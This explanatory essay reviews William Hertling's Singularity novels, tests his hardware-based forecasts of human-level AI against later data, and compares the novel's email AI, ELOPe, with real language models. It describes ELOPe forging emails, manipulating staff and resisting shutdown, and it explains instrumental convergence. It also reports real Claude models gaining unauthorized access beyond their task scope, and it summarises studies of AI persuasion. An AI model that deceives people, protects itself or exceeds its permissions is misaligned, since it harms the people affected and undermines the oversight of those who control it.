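# William Hertling's Singularity novels and his forecasts of emergent AI

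## William Hertling, his four novels and the years they are set in

William Hertling, a native of Brooklyn who lives in Portland, Oregon, is an American programmer and science-fiction writer. Between 2011 and 2015 he published the four novels of the Singularity series, in which artificial intelligence arises by accident. The first AI grows out of a program for rewriting company email. In the same years he kept a blog, where he used the growth of computer hardware to estimate when machines would match the human mind. Many of the dates in the novels and blog posts are not predictions, and any assessment of Hertling as a forecaster depends on separating those from the ones that are.

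### A programmer's first novel

Hertling has worked in the industry he writes about. In *About*, the biography on his website, he recalls growing up on bulletin board systems, the dial-up message boards that preceded the web, and wiring seven phone lines into an Apple //e to run a chat system. He did graduate work in computer science at the University of Arizona, founded the security-software company Tripwire with his friend Gene Kim, and later led social media strategy and developed web services at Hewlett-Packard. Hertling (2013) says the novels draw partly on his experience with recommendation engines, which included entering the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the film service's suggestions. That experience shows in the first book, whose email program learns from past exchanges which wording works on each recipient.

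In the text of a fundraising campaign that he never launched, Hertling says the series began with an argument over lunch. He held that faster and faster processors would inevitably lead to human-level AI. His friend replied that people would still have to write the program, and that they weren't clever enough to write something as clever as themselves. The friend then challenged him to describe how such an AI could come about at all. Hertling says he answered with a scenario extrapolated from programming techniques that already existed.

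The friend's objection shaped the plot more than Hertling's own thesis did. If nobody is clever enough to write a mind on purpose, the mind in the story has to arise by accident. The thesis also appears in the plot, since the email program grows powerful by getting hold of thousands of extra servers. The story meets the friend's challenge by showing that someone who knows the trade can tell the sequence of events without an obvious gap, but that doesn't show the events are likely, let alone inevitable.

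Other accounts differ slightly. Englander (2015), in *The Savvy Self-Publisher*, a profile for the magazine *Poets & Writers*, dates the lunch to 2010 and says the friend suggested the scenario would make a great book. Danaylov (2014), in *William Hertling*, the introduction to a podcast interview, writes that Hertling outlined the plot on "the proverbial paper-napkin". When Hertling announced the novel in December 2011, he said the journey to publication had taken two years, which would put the lunch in 2009.

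As Hertling told it to Englander, he had vacation days he couldn't carry over, so he took December off and finished a 27,000-word first draft on New Year's Eve. Every publisher he tried turned it down, and one editor said he liked singularity stories but not this one. After a writing class, Hertling expanded the draft to nearly 70,000 words, was rejected again and published it himself. He sold about 150 copies in the first month. Then the venture capitalist Brad Feld wrote about the book on his blog, and by the next year Hertling was selling 2,000 books a month. By late 2015 his four novels had sold more than 60,000 copies, and he had cut his programming job to part-time.

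### What the terms mean

The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee, though writers use the word loosely. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* was among Hertling's influences, ties it to hardware a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, objects in its summary *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* that it is unclear why any particular event should happen at that level.

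Human-level AI is AI that can do the full range of mental work a person can. Hertling usually calls it strong AI, and his definition is stricter. In *Avogadro Corp Science Fiction is Becoming Science Fact*, Hertling (2012) defines the intelligence that concerns him as general-purpose, roughly equal to a human's in capacity, "self-motivated" and "independently acting". He sets these conditions because he is worried about an uprising. Dog-level AI might make a fine helper, he writes, and nobody has yet seen dogs revolt. A program that could do any intellectual job, but only when asked, would be human-level AI in the ordinary sense, but its arrival would not fulfil Hertling's forecasts as he defined them.

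Emergent AI is an AI with aims of its own that arises without anyone setting out to build one. Hertling's first two novels are about this kind of AI, and his web page for the first, *Avogadro Corp*, describes the plot as an "accidental creation". On his blog, however, he forecasts that strong AI will come mostly from hobbyists who have bought enough computers and are trying to build it. Strong AI could therefore arrive on the dates he forecasts without emerging by accident, or emerge by accident at some other time.

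### The four novels

Hertling published *Avogadro Corp* in December 2011 and set it in 2015. At a thinly disguised Google, a programmer, David Ryan, runs the Email Language Optimization Project (ELOPe), a program that rewrites emails to make them more persuasive. To save the project from cancellation, he gives the program a hidden instruction to promote its own success, and it soon starts manipulating employees, moving company money and arming itself.

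*A.I. Apocalypse* followed in the spring of 2012 and takes place in 2025. Leon Tsarev, a high school student threatened by the Russian mafia, writes a computer virus that can evolve. It spreads to most of the world's connected devices and brings daily life to a halt. Its descendants become intelligent and form their own society.

*The Last Firewall*, published in August 2013, is set in 2035, when people live among licensed AIs far more intelligent than they are. An AI called Adam has found a way around the restrictions. Catherine Matthews, a nineteen-year-old who can manipulate the network through a brain implant, becomes the main obstacle to its plans.

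*The Turing Exception*, published in March 2015, opens around 2043. Runaway nanotechnology destroys Miami, governments clamp down on AI, and an underground group of AIs called XOR concludes that the Earth has room for AIs or humans but not both. XOR is short for "exclusive or", a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

### Where the years come from

*Avogadro Corp* (2011) is set in 2015, but the novel doesn't state the year. The date comes from *The Technology Behind A.I. Apocalypse* (Hertling, 2013), a blog post from August 2013, twenty months after the novel's publication. In it, Hertling gives 2015, 2025 and 2035 as the settings of his first three novels and remarks that he doesn't say so explicitly in the books. He released the third, *The Last Firewall*, that same month with an announcement that begins "In the year 2035".

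The fourth book has been dated to both 2043 and 2045. According to the publisher's description in Bookwire's *The Turing Exception*, the story begins in 2043. Hertling published the book himself, so he presumably wrote or approved that description. The programmer John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, reviewed the book in Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) and arrived at 2045 by setting each novel ten years after the one before. Both dates may be right, because Feld, who read the book before publication and placed it in the mid-2040s, mentions that it runs quickly through a few years before the main action begins. The ten-year intervals are also approximate. In his review of *A.I. Apocalypse*, Feld writes that ELOPe came into being a dozen years earlier.

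The even spacing suggests that Hertling chose the years to suit a series, since hardware progress wouldn't produce a new crisis every ten years. But the first date, 2015, is close to his calculations. In a table he published in February 2012, someone with 10,000 computers reaches his middle estimate of the human brain's processing power in 2016, and ELOPe runs on the servers of the largest internet company in the world. Hertling doesn't draw the connection himself. Some readers may see the date as a forecast, but his figures show only that the story was not absurd for 2015.

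*Avogadro Corp* raises a further difficulty because there are two versions of it. Hertling explains that he was still getting bad reviews for typos and grammar and wanted to bring the book up to the standard of the others. But he told Englander that the revision was extensive, involved a new editor and copyeditor, and lasted from about December 2013 to April 2014. Anyone who quotes the novel as evidence of foresight therefore has to name the edition, since a sentence in the 2014 text may have been written more than two years after the book first came out, while the technology was changing.

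### How readers received the books

*Wired* called *Avogadro Corp* "chilling and compelling", a phrase Hertling has used on his site ever since. The book won *Foreword Reviews*' science fiction award for 2011, and each of its three sequels was nominated for the Prometheus Award. Walker reviewed the whole series enthusiastically. In Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014), he wrote that many authors had described an AI taking over society, but that having it happen purely through an email service was "beyond clever". He also thought Hertling had the feel of a high-tech company exactly right. In his review of the second book, also at Fourmilab, he praised Hertling for understanding how fast things would move once an AI was running on billions of machines.

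In *After the Singularity*, Warwick found the first two novels sobering but called *The Last Firewall* a disappointment and gave it three out of five. Hertling reported that people either loved the technology in the first two books or thought it utterly implausible.

Much of the praise came from people in the technology business, where Hertling had sought it by sending copies to the chief executives of a hundred start-ups. Some of them also had a connection to the books. Feld, for example, read drafts and appears as a minor character in *The Last Firewall*. Such readers are good judges of whether an office or a server farm is realistic, but knowing how start-ups work doesn't help much in judging whether an email program could acquire a will of its own.

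In February 2012, Feld wrote that *Avogadro Corp* described issues which people already faced and which "will impact us by 2015, if not sooner". He was writing about "issues" and gave no date for human-level AI. Hertling put the remark on the book's web page as an endorsement, where it can be mistaken for a prediction that the novel would come true in the year it is set. If the remark is a forecast, it is Feld's and not Hertling's.

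### Forecasts, reported successes and fictional details

Hertling made several advance forecasts, meaning statements published before the event that the event could prove wrong. In February 2012, Hertling wrote that the emergence of strong AI would be "an absolute certainty" by 2052. In a later guest post for Feld's blog, Hertling expected a general-purpose computer able to simulate human-level intelligence between 2024 and 2050. Such forecasts are the best evidence there is about a forecaster because they can count against him as well as for him, but one correct forecast proves little. A twenty-six-year range is hard to miss if the event happens at all in the author's lifetime. The field also has a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined past predictions of when AI would arrive and found that no group of predictors, including experts, stood out from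 the rest. They also found that predictors tended to place AI fifteen to twenty-five years ahead, whatever the year. Someone who names a good date may have been lucky, so the reasoning behind the date needs checking too.

Hertling says he used a spreadsheet of his old computers to predict when music sharing and streaming video would take off, and that Napster in 1999 and YouTube in 2005 proved him right. This may well be true, and he names a witness, Gene Kim, who laughed at the video prediction. But he points to no version that he published at the time, and his accounts differ on when he started the spreadsheet. He dates it to 1998 in the 2012 post and to the mid-1990s in the guest post. The difference hardly matters for YouTube, but it means he could have predicted Napster several years ahead or only one. These recollections show how Hertling thinks about the future and give some reason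 to take his method seriously, but they can't show how often it works, because he may not have mentioned his misses.

Fictional details are the weakest evidence of what Hertling expects to happen, even when they come with a year. His rule for the novels is that everything in them already exists, is in active research or follows from current trends. A novelist can follow that rule by writing about things that could happen, without believing that they will. *A.I. Apocalypse* is the clearest case. Hertling considers it inevitable that intelligence will one day evolve out of simple computer viruses, since he sees this as just life on a different material, but he concedes that it probably couldn't happen as quickly as in the book. He is therefore predicting the event without endorsing the date the novel seems to give it.

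Readers don't always observe the difference. One Amazon reviewer marked *A.I. Apocalypse* down for failing to foresee Google Glass, the computer built into a pair of spectacles, as if the novel were meant to predict all the technology of 2025. Hertling has blurred the line himself. In the summer of 2013, shortly before *The Last Firewall* appeared, he complained cheerfully that "stuff keeps coming true before I can get the books out". His example was the novel's supersonic train, which runs underground in a partial vacuum. He was referring to Elon Musk's promise to publish a design for a very fast train on August 12.

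## Forecasting human-level AI from hardware trends

Hertling explained his forecasting method in *How to Predict the Future*, an April 2013 guest post for Brad Feld's blog. He recalls that as a graduate student in the 1990s he studied how to send video over computer networks, and for several years he kept hearing that next year would be the year for video. Dozens of researchers were improving the compression and the network protocols, but the prediction kept failing. Frustrated, he stopped trying to forecast software. Instead, he recorded the processing power, memory, disk space and modem speed of old computers in a spreadsheet, and looked for the year when the hardware alone would be good enough.

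### The three steps

Hertling first calculates a technology's annual growth rate, which he says he can do reliably from just two data points. His example is the speed of personal computers in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An Intel Pentium Pro ran at 541 MIPS in 1996, and an Intel Core i7 ran at 177,730 MIPS in 2011. Speed therefore increased 328.5-fold in 15 years, or by a factor of about 1.47 a year (the fifteenth root of 328.5).

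To project computing power in 2025, 14 years after 2011, he multiplies 177,730 MIPS by the annual growth rate 14 times and gets about 39.7 million MIPS. He calls this a "linear trend" because it proceeds smoothly, though compound growth is exponential. He likes to check his method by testing whether an old data point and one about halfway to the present would have predicted today's value. Using the speeds of his 1986 and 1998 modems, he got a prediction of 25 megabits a second for 2012, when his actual connection ran at 30.

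The last step is to work out what hardware an invention needs. For streaming video, Hertling assumed a minimal picture of 320 by 200 pixels, refreshed 16 times a second, with one byte per pixel. This requires 1,024,000 bytes, or about 8.2 megabits, per second. He assumed that compression would reduce this to a fifth, or about 1.6 megabits per second, which his trend for connection speeds reached in 2005.

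The calculation tolerates fairly large mistakes. His figures for 2005 and 2012 imply that connection speeds were growing by almost half every year, so assuming twice as much compression would have moved the date by less than two years. An error in the requirement multiplies the hardware needed but only adds years to the date. The requirement was easy to estimate within a factor of two or three for video, but it isn't for a human mind.

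### What the range 2024 to 2050 means

Hertling's forecast date for human-level AI depended on which estimate of the brain's complexity he chose and how many computers somebody used. In later slides he gave the range as 2025 to 2050.

At 1.47 times a year, computing power grows about 23,000-fold in 26 years, so the range allows for that much uncertainty in the computing required. If the brain is 1,000 times more complex than he thought, the date is only about 18 years later. Using 1,000 computers instead of one makes it earlier by the same amount.

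Published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by at least that much. Grace (2015) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put the brain at around 100 million MIPS. A single personal computer on Hertling's curve passes that figure in 2027, and a cluster of 1,000 would have passed it in 2009. But Hertling wrote that human-level AI in 2024 would need a cluster of more than 1,000 computers, which on his curve means at least 27 billion MIPS, or 270 times Moravec's figure. Even that may be too low. Dettmers (2015) argues that the usual estimates miss much of what neurons do, since proteins inside a cell process information even when the cell isn't firing, and that correcting just one such omission raises the estimate by several orders of magnitude.

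The early end of the range also depends on who is doing the work. Hertling's earlier table gives a date of 2016 for somebody with 10,000 computers, eight years before the supposed earliest date. He prefers to base his calculations on machines he could own himself, because supercomputers aren't open to the public.

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017, last updated in 2020) gives a 30% chance that hardware matching the brain's computations at a similar cost already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would arrive later. These probabilities cover only the hardware, not human-level AI itself.

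### Checking the processor curve

Hertling's projection for processor speed failed almost immediately. The table compares it with the measured speeds of some of the fastest desktop and workstation chips of later years.

| Year | Projection (MIPS) | Chip | Measured (MIPS) | Share of projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 566,000 | Intel Core i7 5960X | 298,000 | 53% |
| 2016 | 1.23 million | Intel Core i7 6950X | 320,000 | 26% |
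| 2019 | 3.9 million | AMD Ryzen 9 3950X | 749,000 | 19% |
| 2020 | 5.75 million | AMD Threadripper 3990X (64 cores) | 2.36 million | 41% |
| 2024 | 27 million | AMD Ryzen 9 9950X | about 873,000 | 3% |

The last measurement comes from a similar test in HotHardware's *Ryzen 9 9950X And 9900X Review*, so it is only roughly comparable, and MIPS is a poor measure of processor speed in any case. But these problems can't explain a thirtyfold gap. The 2024 chip is about as fast as Hertling expected a 2015 chip to be. Speed grew about 13% a year from 2011 to 2024, compared with the 47% he expected. At 13% a year, a thousandfold gain takes 56 years instead of 18.

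Graphics chips change the result. They do thousands of simple calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks far better than most other programs. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a card for home computers released in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs 104.8 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Counting each operation as one instruction, which favors the card, that is about 105 million MIPS, more than two and a half times Hertling's projection for 2025 and slightly above Moravec's figure for the brain. Hertling had said that if one technology ran out, another would keep up roughly the same pace, and he suggested graphene or quantum processors. Graphics chips, which many of his readers already had in their computers, kept up the pace instead, but only for some kinds of work, including AI.

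### The other dated forecasts

Hertling's successes with Napster and YouTube are weaker evidence because he reported them after the fact. YouTube is also hard to score because people had been watching small, jerky clips online for years before it.

Hertling's forecast that personal computers would match IBM's Watson by about 2025 came true in part, for the kind of arithmetic that AI now relies on. Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, ran on about three million dollars' worth of hardware and performed 80 trillion operations a second on the standard supercomputer test. The RTX 5090 graphics card is faster than that at the precision normal for graphics, but at the higher precision used in the test it performs only 1.64 trillion operations a second. It also has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with Watson's 16 terabytes.

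Hertling was wrong about hard drives. Around 2006 he plotted the capacity of magnetic drives against that of flash memory, projected that flash would overtake them in 2016, and forecast that manufacturers would make the last magnetic drive that year. He later moved the date to 2020, but manufacturers are still making them in 2026. His mistake was to assume that magnetic drives would become useless once flash overtook them in capacity. People who store data in bulk care about the price per byte, which is higher for flash because it is the better medium.

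Hertling forecast that computers would be small enough to implant in the brain in 2030. He compared an Apple //e of 1986, at 1,782 cubic inches, with a Motorola phone of 2012, at about 6, and projected a computer of 0.12 cubic inches for 2030. He describes this as less than a quarter of an inch on a side, but a cube of that volume is about half an inch on a side, and his curve doesn't reach a quarter-inch cube until 2039. He admits that the trend is poor, because a projection from the Apple through a 1996 laptop gives a phone of one cubic inch in 2012, not six. Phones have also stopped shrinking since 2012.

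In May 2014, Hertling applied the same trend to data centers. He estimated that by about 2035 a computer would be the size of a stick of chewing gum and 2,000 times as powerful as one from 2014 (Hertling, 2014). His living room could hold 100,000 of them, which he equated to "about two million 2014 computers", or roughly all of Google's computing power. (His figures give 200 million.) He expected people to keep their programs and data on their own devices, because faster hardware does little to reduce the delay in reaching a distant server. The huge data centers then under construction would be "totally obsolete in twenty years", replaced by ones the size of a closet.

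That forecast runs until 2034, but so far the industry has moved toward larger sites. Epoch AI estimates in "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" (September 2026) that the largest operating AI site, Colossus 2, has 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Hertling asked how small a room could hold the computing that Google did in 2014. He didn't allow for companies using cheaper computing to do far more of it. That omission is odd because the AI in his first novel needs so many servers.

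### Can a forecaster ignore software?

Hertling forecasts from hardware because he assumes that an invention can't exist until the hardware is good enough and becomes inevitable once enough people have that hardware. The first assumption is sound if the forecaster knows what hardware the invention requires. Hertling applied it well when he dismissed the plans of Lifenaut, a company that archives people's data to simulate their personalities after death, arguing that the hardware wouldn't exist before 2024.

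Critics object to the second half. Open Philanthropy, in a discussion of such forecasts, calls it a "basic objection" that doing what the brain does takes more than hardware. The history of supercomputers supports this objection. An essay from the Foresight Institute, written while IBM was still designing its Roadrunner supercomputer, rates a $30 million IBM Blue Gene at more than 100 trillion instructions a second. By Moravec's estimate, then, rich institutions owned human-level hardware before 2010, but none had a program close to human level to run on it. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), Moravec himself allowed for a long delay, expecting machines of that speed to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050.

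Hertling heard a version of the objection at the South by Southwest festival in 2012, where a roboticist on his panel said that AI consists of hard problems that only very talented researchers can solve, one at a time. Hertling didn't dispute the difficulty, but he answered that the world is full of talented people and that progress comes quickly when enough of them work in the open. When others said that chips would soon hit a physical limit, he replied that he had been reading such warnings since the mid-1980s and that engineers had always found a way around the limits. He conceded that some trends do end. For example, someone extrapolating the growth of horse traffic in the 1890s would have wrongly predicted that New York would be buried in manure.

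Researchers can now measure how much software contributed. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues studied more than 200 evaluations of language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, compared with 1.47 in Hertling's spreadsheet. Over ten years, that rate would compound to a factor of about 33,000, more than the entire width of his range. But they also found that growth in computing power contributed more to the overall improvement than better algorithms did.

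Gains from hardware and gains from algorithms are hard to separate. Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), traced most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They found that its advantage over the older design grows with computing power, so on a small machine it would have looked like a modest improvement. This gives Hertling's view some support, since more hardware made better algorithms more effective. His arithmetic holds up less well, because the hardware grew largely through companies buying enormous numbers of chips, while his curve follows a single desktop computer.

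He also assumed that software couldn't do the brain's work with less computation than the brain uses. When people suggested it might, he answered that he would "bet on millions of years of evolution". If they were right, human-level AI could arrive before the date he forecast from hardware trends, and his method wouldn't give even a lower limit.

### Hobbyists and laboratories

Hertling thought cheap hardware would advance AI by letting amateurs work on it. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Future of Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Is Open*, a guest post from April 2012, he compared AI researchers to the editors of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, who would not have expected volunteers to overtake them with Wikipedia. His main example was the amateur drone community, which had built a $500 autopilot when a laboratory version had once cost $20,000. DIY Drones, the community's site, reprinted his conclusion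 that the cost barrier in robotics and AI was disappearing, and that open-source robotics would take off once it was gone. A year later he predicted that when personal computers matched Watson, hundreds of thousands of enthusiasts would contribute to an open-source equivalent, and "then AI will really take off".

AI took off first, and it did so in laboratories. The strongest public models of late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which spend more than any group of volunteers could raise. Wikipedia was a misleading comparison because volunteers can write articles separately, while training a large model takes thousands of chips working closely together for weeks. Enthusiasts can't easily supply that by pooling home computers.

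Hertling was more accurate about how quickly the public would catch up. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) compared the best closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Hobbyists can therefore adapt and build on models close to the state of the art, much as Hertling hoped. But they depend on the companies that trained both models and chose to give them away, whereas Hertling expected the hobbyists themselves to be the source of the invention.

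### The forecast in late 2026

The range 2024 to 2050 looks more plausible now than it did to the people Hertling was arguing with. In the 2013 post, he describes a panel where the other speakers and most of the audience thought strong AI was fifty years off. In "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI (November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month. The problem had been open since 1859, and the proof came out of work with the company's AI, Claude. But the abilities of these systems are uneven. Decrypt (October 2026) reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind.

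Some forecasters expect the remaining gap to close soon. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update", the AI Futures Project (November 2026) judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The project has just moved its dates sharply closer, but past forecasts of this sort are a reason for caution. According to Muehlhauser (2016), the mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an explosion of machine intelligence would come in 1978, but by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine only in about 1994.

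Whether Hertling was right depends on how his 2013 forecast is read. Read literally, it is about when a computer will be *able* to simulate human-level intelligence, a claim about hardware capacity that nobody can check without knowing how much computing the brain does. If the forecast is about human-level AI in the ordinary sense, the AI Futures Project's dates would put the arrival in the first few years of his range. His own stricter definition also requires the AI to be self-motivated. Today's agents, language models with tools that carry out tasks over many steps, can work for long stretches without help, but they normally start from a task that somebody has given them.

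## ELOPe compared with real language models

The trouble in *Avogadro Corp* starts with a shortage of servers. In Hertling's synopsis, David Ryan and his chief architect, Mike Williams, have shown that ELOPe works, but Ryan hasn't told the company's executives that it needs thousands of times more servers than any other project. The vice president of operations gives the team two weeks to reduce ELOPe's server load or lose the servers, and losing them would end the project.

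A few days before the deadline, they still can't make the program faster, so Ryan stays up late and changes its purpose. According to Walker's review at Fourmilab, Ryan reasons that the project's real problem is getting the people in charge to hand over servers, and that ELOPe is designed to persuade people. He gives it a directive to maximize the project's success and lets it secretly alter any company email that mentions ELOPe.

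The trick works, and the project receives 5,000 servers from other divisions and specialists to speed up the code. Ryan now has what he wanted, but the directive is still running, so ELOPe keeps collecting resources and starts acting against people who might interfere. Employees who look too closely at the project lose access to their accounts. A false errand takes Williams to Wisconsin, out of contact, just when Ryan needs him. Orders go out for unexplained upgrades to the company's floating data centers.

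The first solid evidence comes from Gene Keyes, an old auditor who distrusts computers and works from printouts. Alone in the building during the two-week holiday shutdown, he finds one financial discrepancy after another. ELOPe can't change his printed copies of emails about purchases, though it can rewrite the originals.

Ryan, Williams and Keyes then try to shut the program down, and it anticipates each attempt. Before the last one, Williams notices from the news that ELOPe seems to be fostering peace agreements and stabilizing financial markets, so they have to decide whether to stop it. The news is weak evidence of good will. Peace and stable markets also help a program that needs its company to keep buying servers, so ELOPe might do the same things even if it had no interest in human welfare.

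### How ELOPe works

ELOPe begins as an ordinary product. Ryan's assignment, as quoted in the review on Mal Warwick on Books, is to help users write "more compelling, effective communications". The program compares a draft with the recipient's earlier correspondence and suggests wording that has worked on that person before. In the pilot test it works even on members of the project team, who know the software has improved the messages they are reading.

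In his 2013 post on the technology behind the novel, Hertling gave a status to each of eight ideas in it. He marked six as real, including the underground data center and the armed robots, and one, the floating data center, as research. He marked only ELOPe's central skill, optimizing language, as "Made Up". He wrote that this skill wasn't impossible, but that it wasn't a straightforward extrapolation either.

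Hertling relied on an analysis by Jacob Perkins, the chief technology officer of Weotta, who divided the skill into three parts. The program has to work out what an email is about, learn which emails got the result their senders wanted, and generate new text. Programming libraries already existed to help with the first and third parts. Perkins thought the second would take an enormous amount of hand-checked training data.

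It would also take many models, because people respond differently from one another and from topic to topic. Perkins's solution was to group people by how they react to each topic and build a separate language model for each group. With 500 topics and 20 groups per topic, that makes 10,000 models. He pointed out that ELOPe's need for so many servers, which the whole plot depends on, follows from this.

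The story also depends on a company that makes its decisions by email. Hertling had worked at one, and from 2003 to 2011 all his close colleagues were in other places. In an example he gives of how ELOPe could exploit this, it writes to an employee in a manager's name just before the manager goes on vacation, explains a decision and asks the employee to handle questions about it. Everyone else hears that the manager has decided and that the employee can explain. The forgery is hard to doubt because the employee is real and sincere. Some Google staff who read the book told Hertling that it wouldn't work at Google, because they did much more of their business face to face.

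### Why a narrow goal can lead to self-protection

Ryan's directive gives ELOPe a reason to protect itself, even if ELOPe has no fear of death and the directive doesn't mention survival. A canceled project can't succeed, so any action that makes cancellation less likely serves the goal. An auditor with a folder of discrepancies makes cancellation more likely, and extra servers make ELOPe better at persuading people. If ELOPe can foresee these effects and the goal doesn't limit the means, it has reason to obstruct the auditor and acquire servers. The same reasoning applies to most other goals. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which systems with very different goals have reasons to seek the same few things, including resources and their own continued operation.

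ELOPe is an especially easy case because the program is itself the project, so Ryan has very nearly told it to preserve itself. He has also told it to work in secret. The deception in the story therefore begins as a human design decision.

The step from choosing words to making plans is harder. A program that can predict which phrases will please a vice president can't necessarily work out that an architect would cause it fewer problems in Wisconsin. Hertling's list explains how ELOPe could carry out a plan. For example, it includes an email-to-web bridge, a type of service that had existed since the 1990s and lets someone with only an email connection use websites. The list doesn't explain how ELOPe could make a plan in the first place. Walker leaves open whether ELOPe is conscious and compares it with IBM's Watson, which hardly anyone thought was conscious. The comparison addresses consciousness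 but not planning, since Watson didn't make plans outside its quiz show.

### Email assistants since 2015

In November 2015, the year the novel is set, Google announced Smart Reply, which analyzes an incoming email and offers the user a few short answers. Hertling called it "not exactly ELOPe, but definitely getting closer all the time". Smart Compose, which followed in 2018, finishes sentences as the user types them.

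Both Google tools predict what the user would probably write. ELOPe predicts what wording will get the user what they want, which Perkins found so difficult and neither Google tool attempted. The drafting tools of 2026 come closer. They write a whole message from a one-line request and will make it firmer or more tactful on demand. Their underlying language models have also been trained on people's ratings of their answers, so they have learned something about what readers like. But those ratings don't show which emails got a budget approved.

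Perkins's thousands of separate models turned out to be unnecessary, because a single large model can read a recipient's earlier messages along with the request and adapt its wording to them. The remaining difference is mostly that ELOPe acts without the sender's permission. It changes messages after the sender has finished with them, whereas the user of a drafting tool normally reads the text before sending it.

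### Measured persuasion

ELOPe's colleagues find it uncannily persuasive, and researchers have now tested whether real models are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The researchers gave the human persuaders cash prizes, and the debaters among them also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research.

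| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

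The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of humans and AIs, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Whether participants felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

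ELOPe persuades by finding the right words for each reader, while the real models did best by supplying more facts, or apparent facts, than a human could type. ELOPe couldn't do the same, because it has to pass for a colleague, and a colleague whose notes suddenly ran to 300 words would attract attention. On these results, a real ELOPe writing messages of normal length might persuade about as well as a champion debater. That would still be useful to it, but a good part of its power in the book comes from forging messages in other people's names. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Hertling's example of the vacationing manager is manipulation, and the experiments didn't test that kind of impersonation.

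The fourth experiment is closer to ELOPe's purpose because it measured whether people would hand something over. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a much smaller stake than 5,000 servers. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

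The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the first three experiments, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. Fading would matter a good deal to a political campaign but not much to ELOPe, because the servers a vice president approves in December would already be running by the summer, when the vice president may have doubts.

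A second study, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested covert persuasion by randomly dividing 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

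The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. That counts heavily against the later part of the novel, in which ELOPe influences government policy, but less against the beginning. The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, whereas employees have to read their work email, and ELOPe needs to persuade only a few people at the right moment.

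*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, yet finds no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. This isn't conclusive, because successful covert influence would be hard to detect. But with so many possible users, some would probably have been clumsy enough to get caught.

### Narrow tasks on real systems

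The closest real parallel to Ryan's directive comes from security testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

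The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations. In all these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's general releases.

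Anthropic blamed its operational security and two faults in the models, which *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". The second fault could also describe ELOPe, which harms people because doing so helps it with its job, although nobody asks it to.

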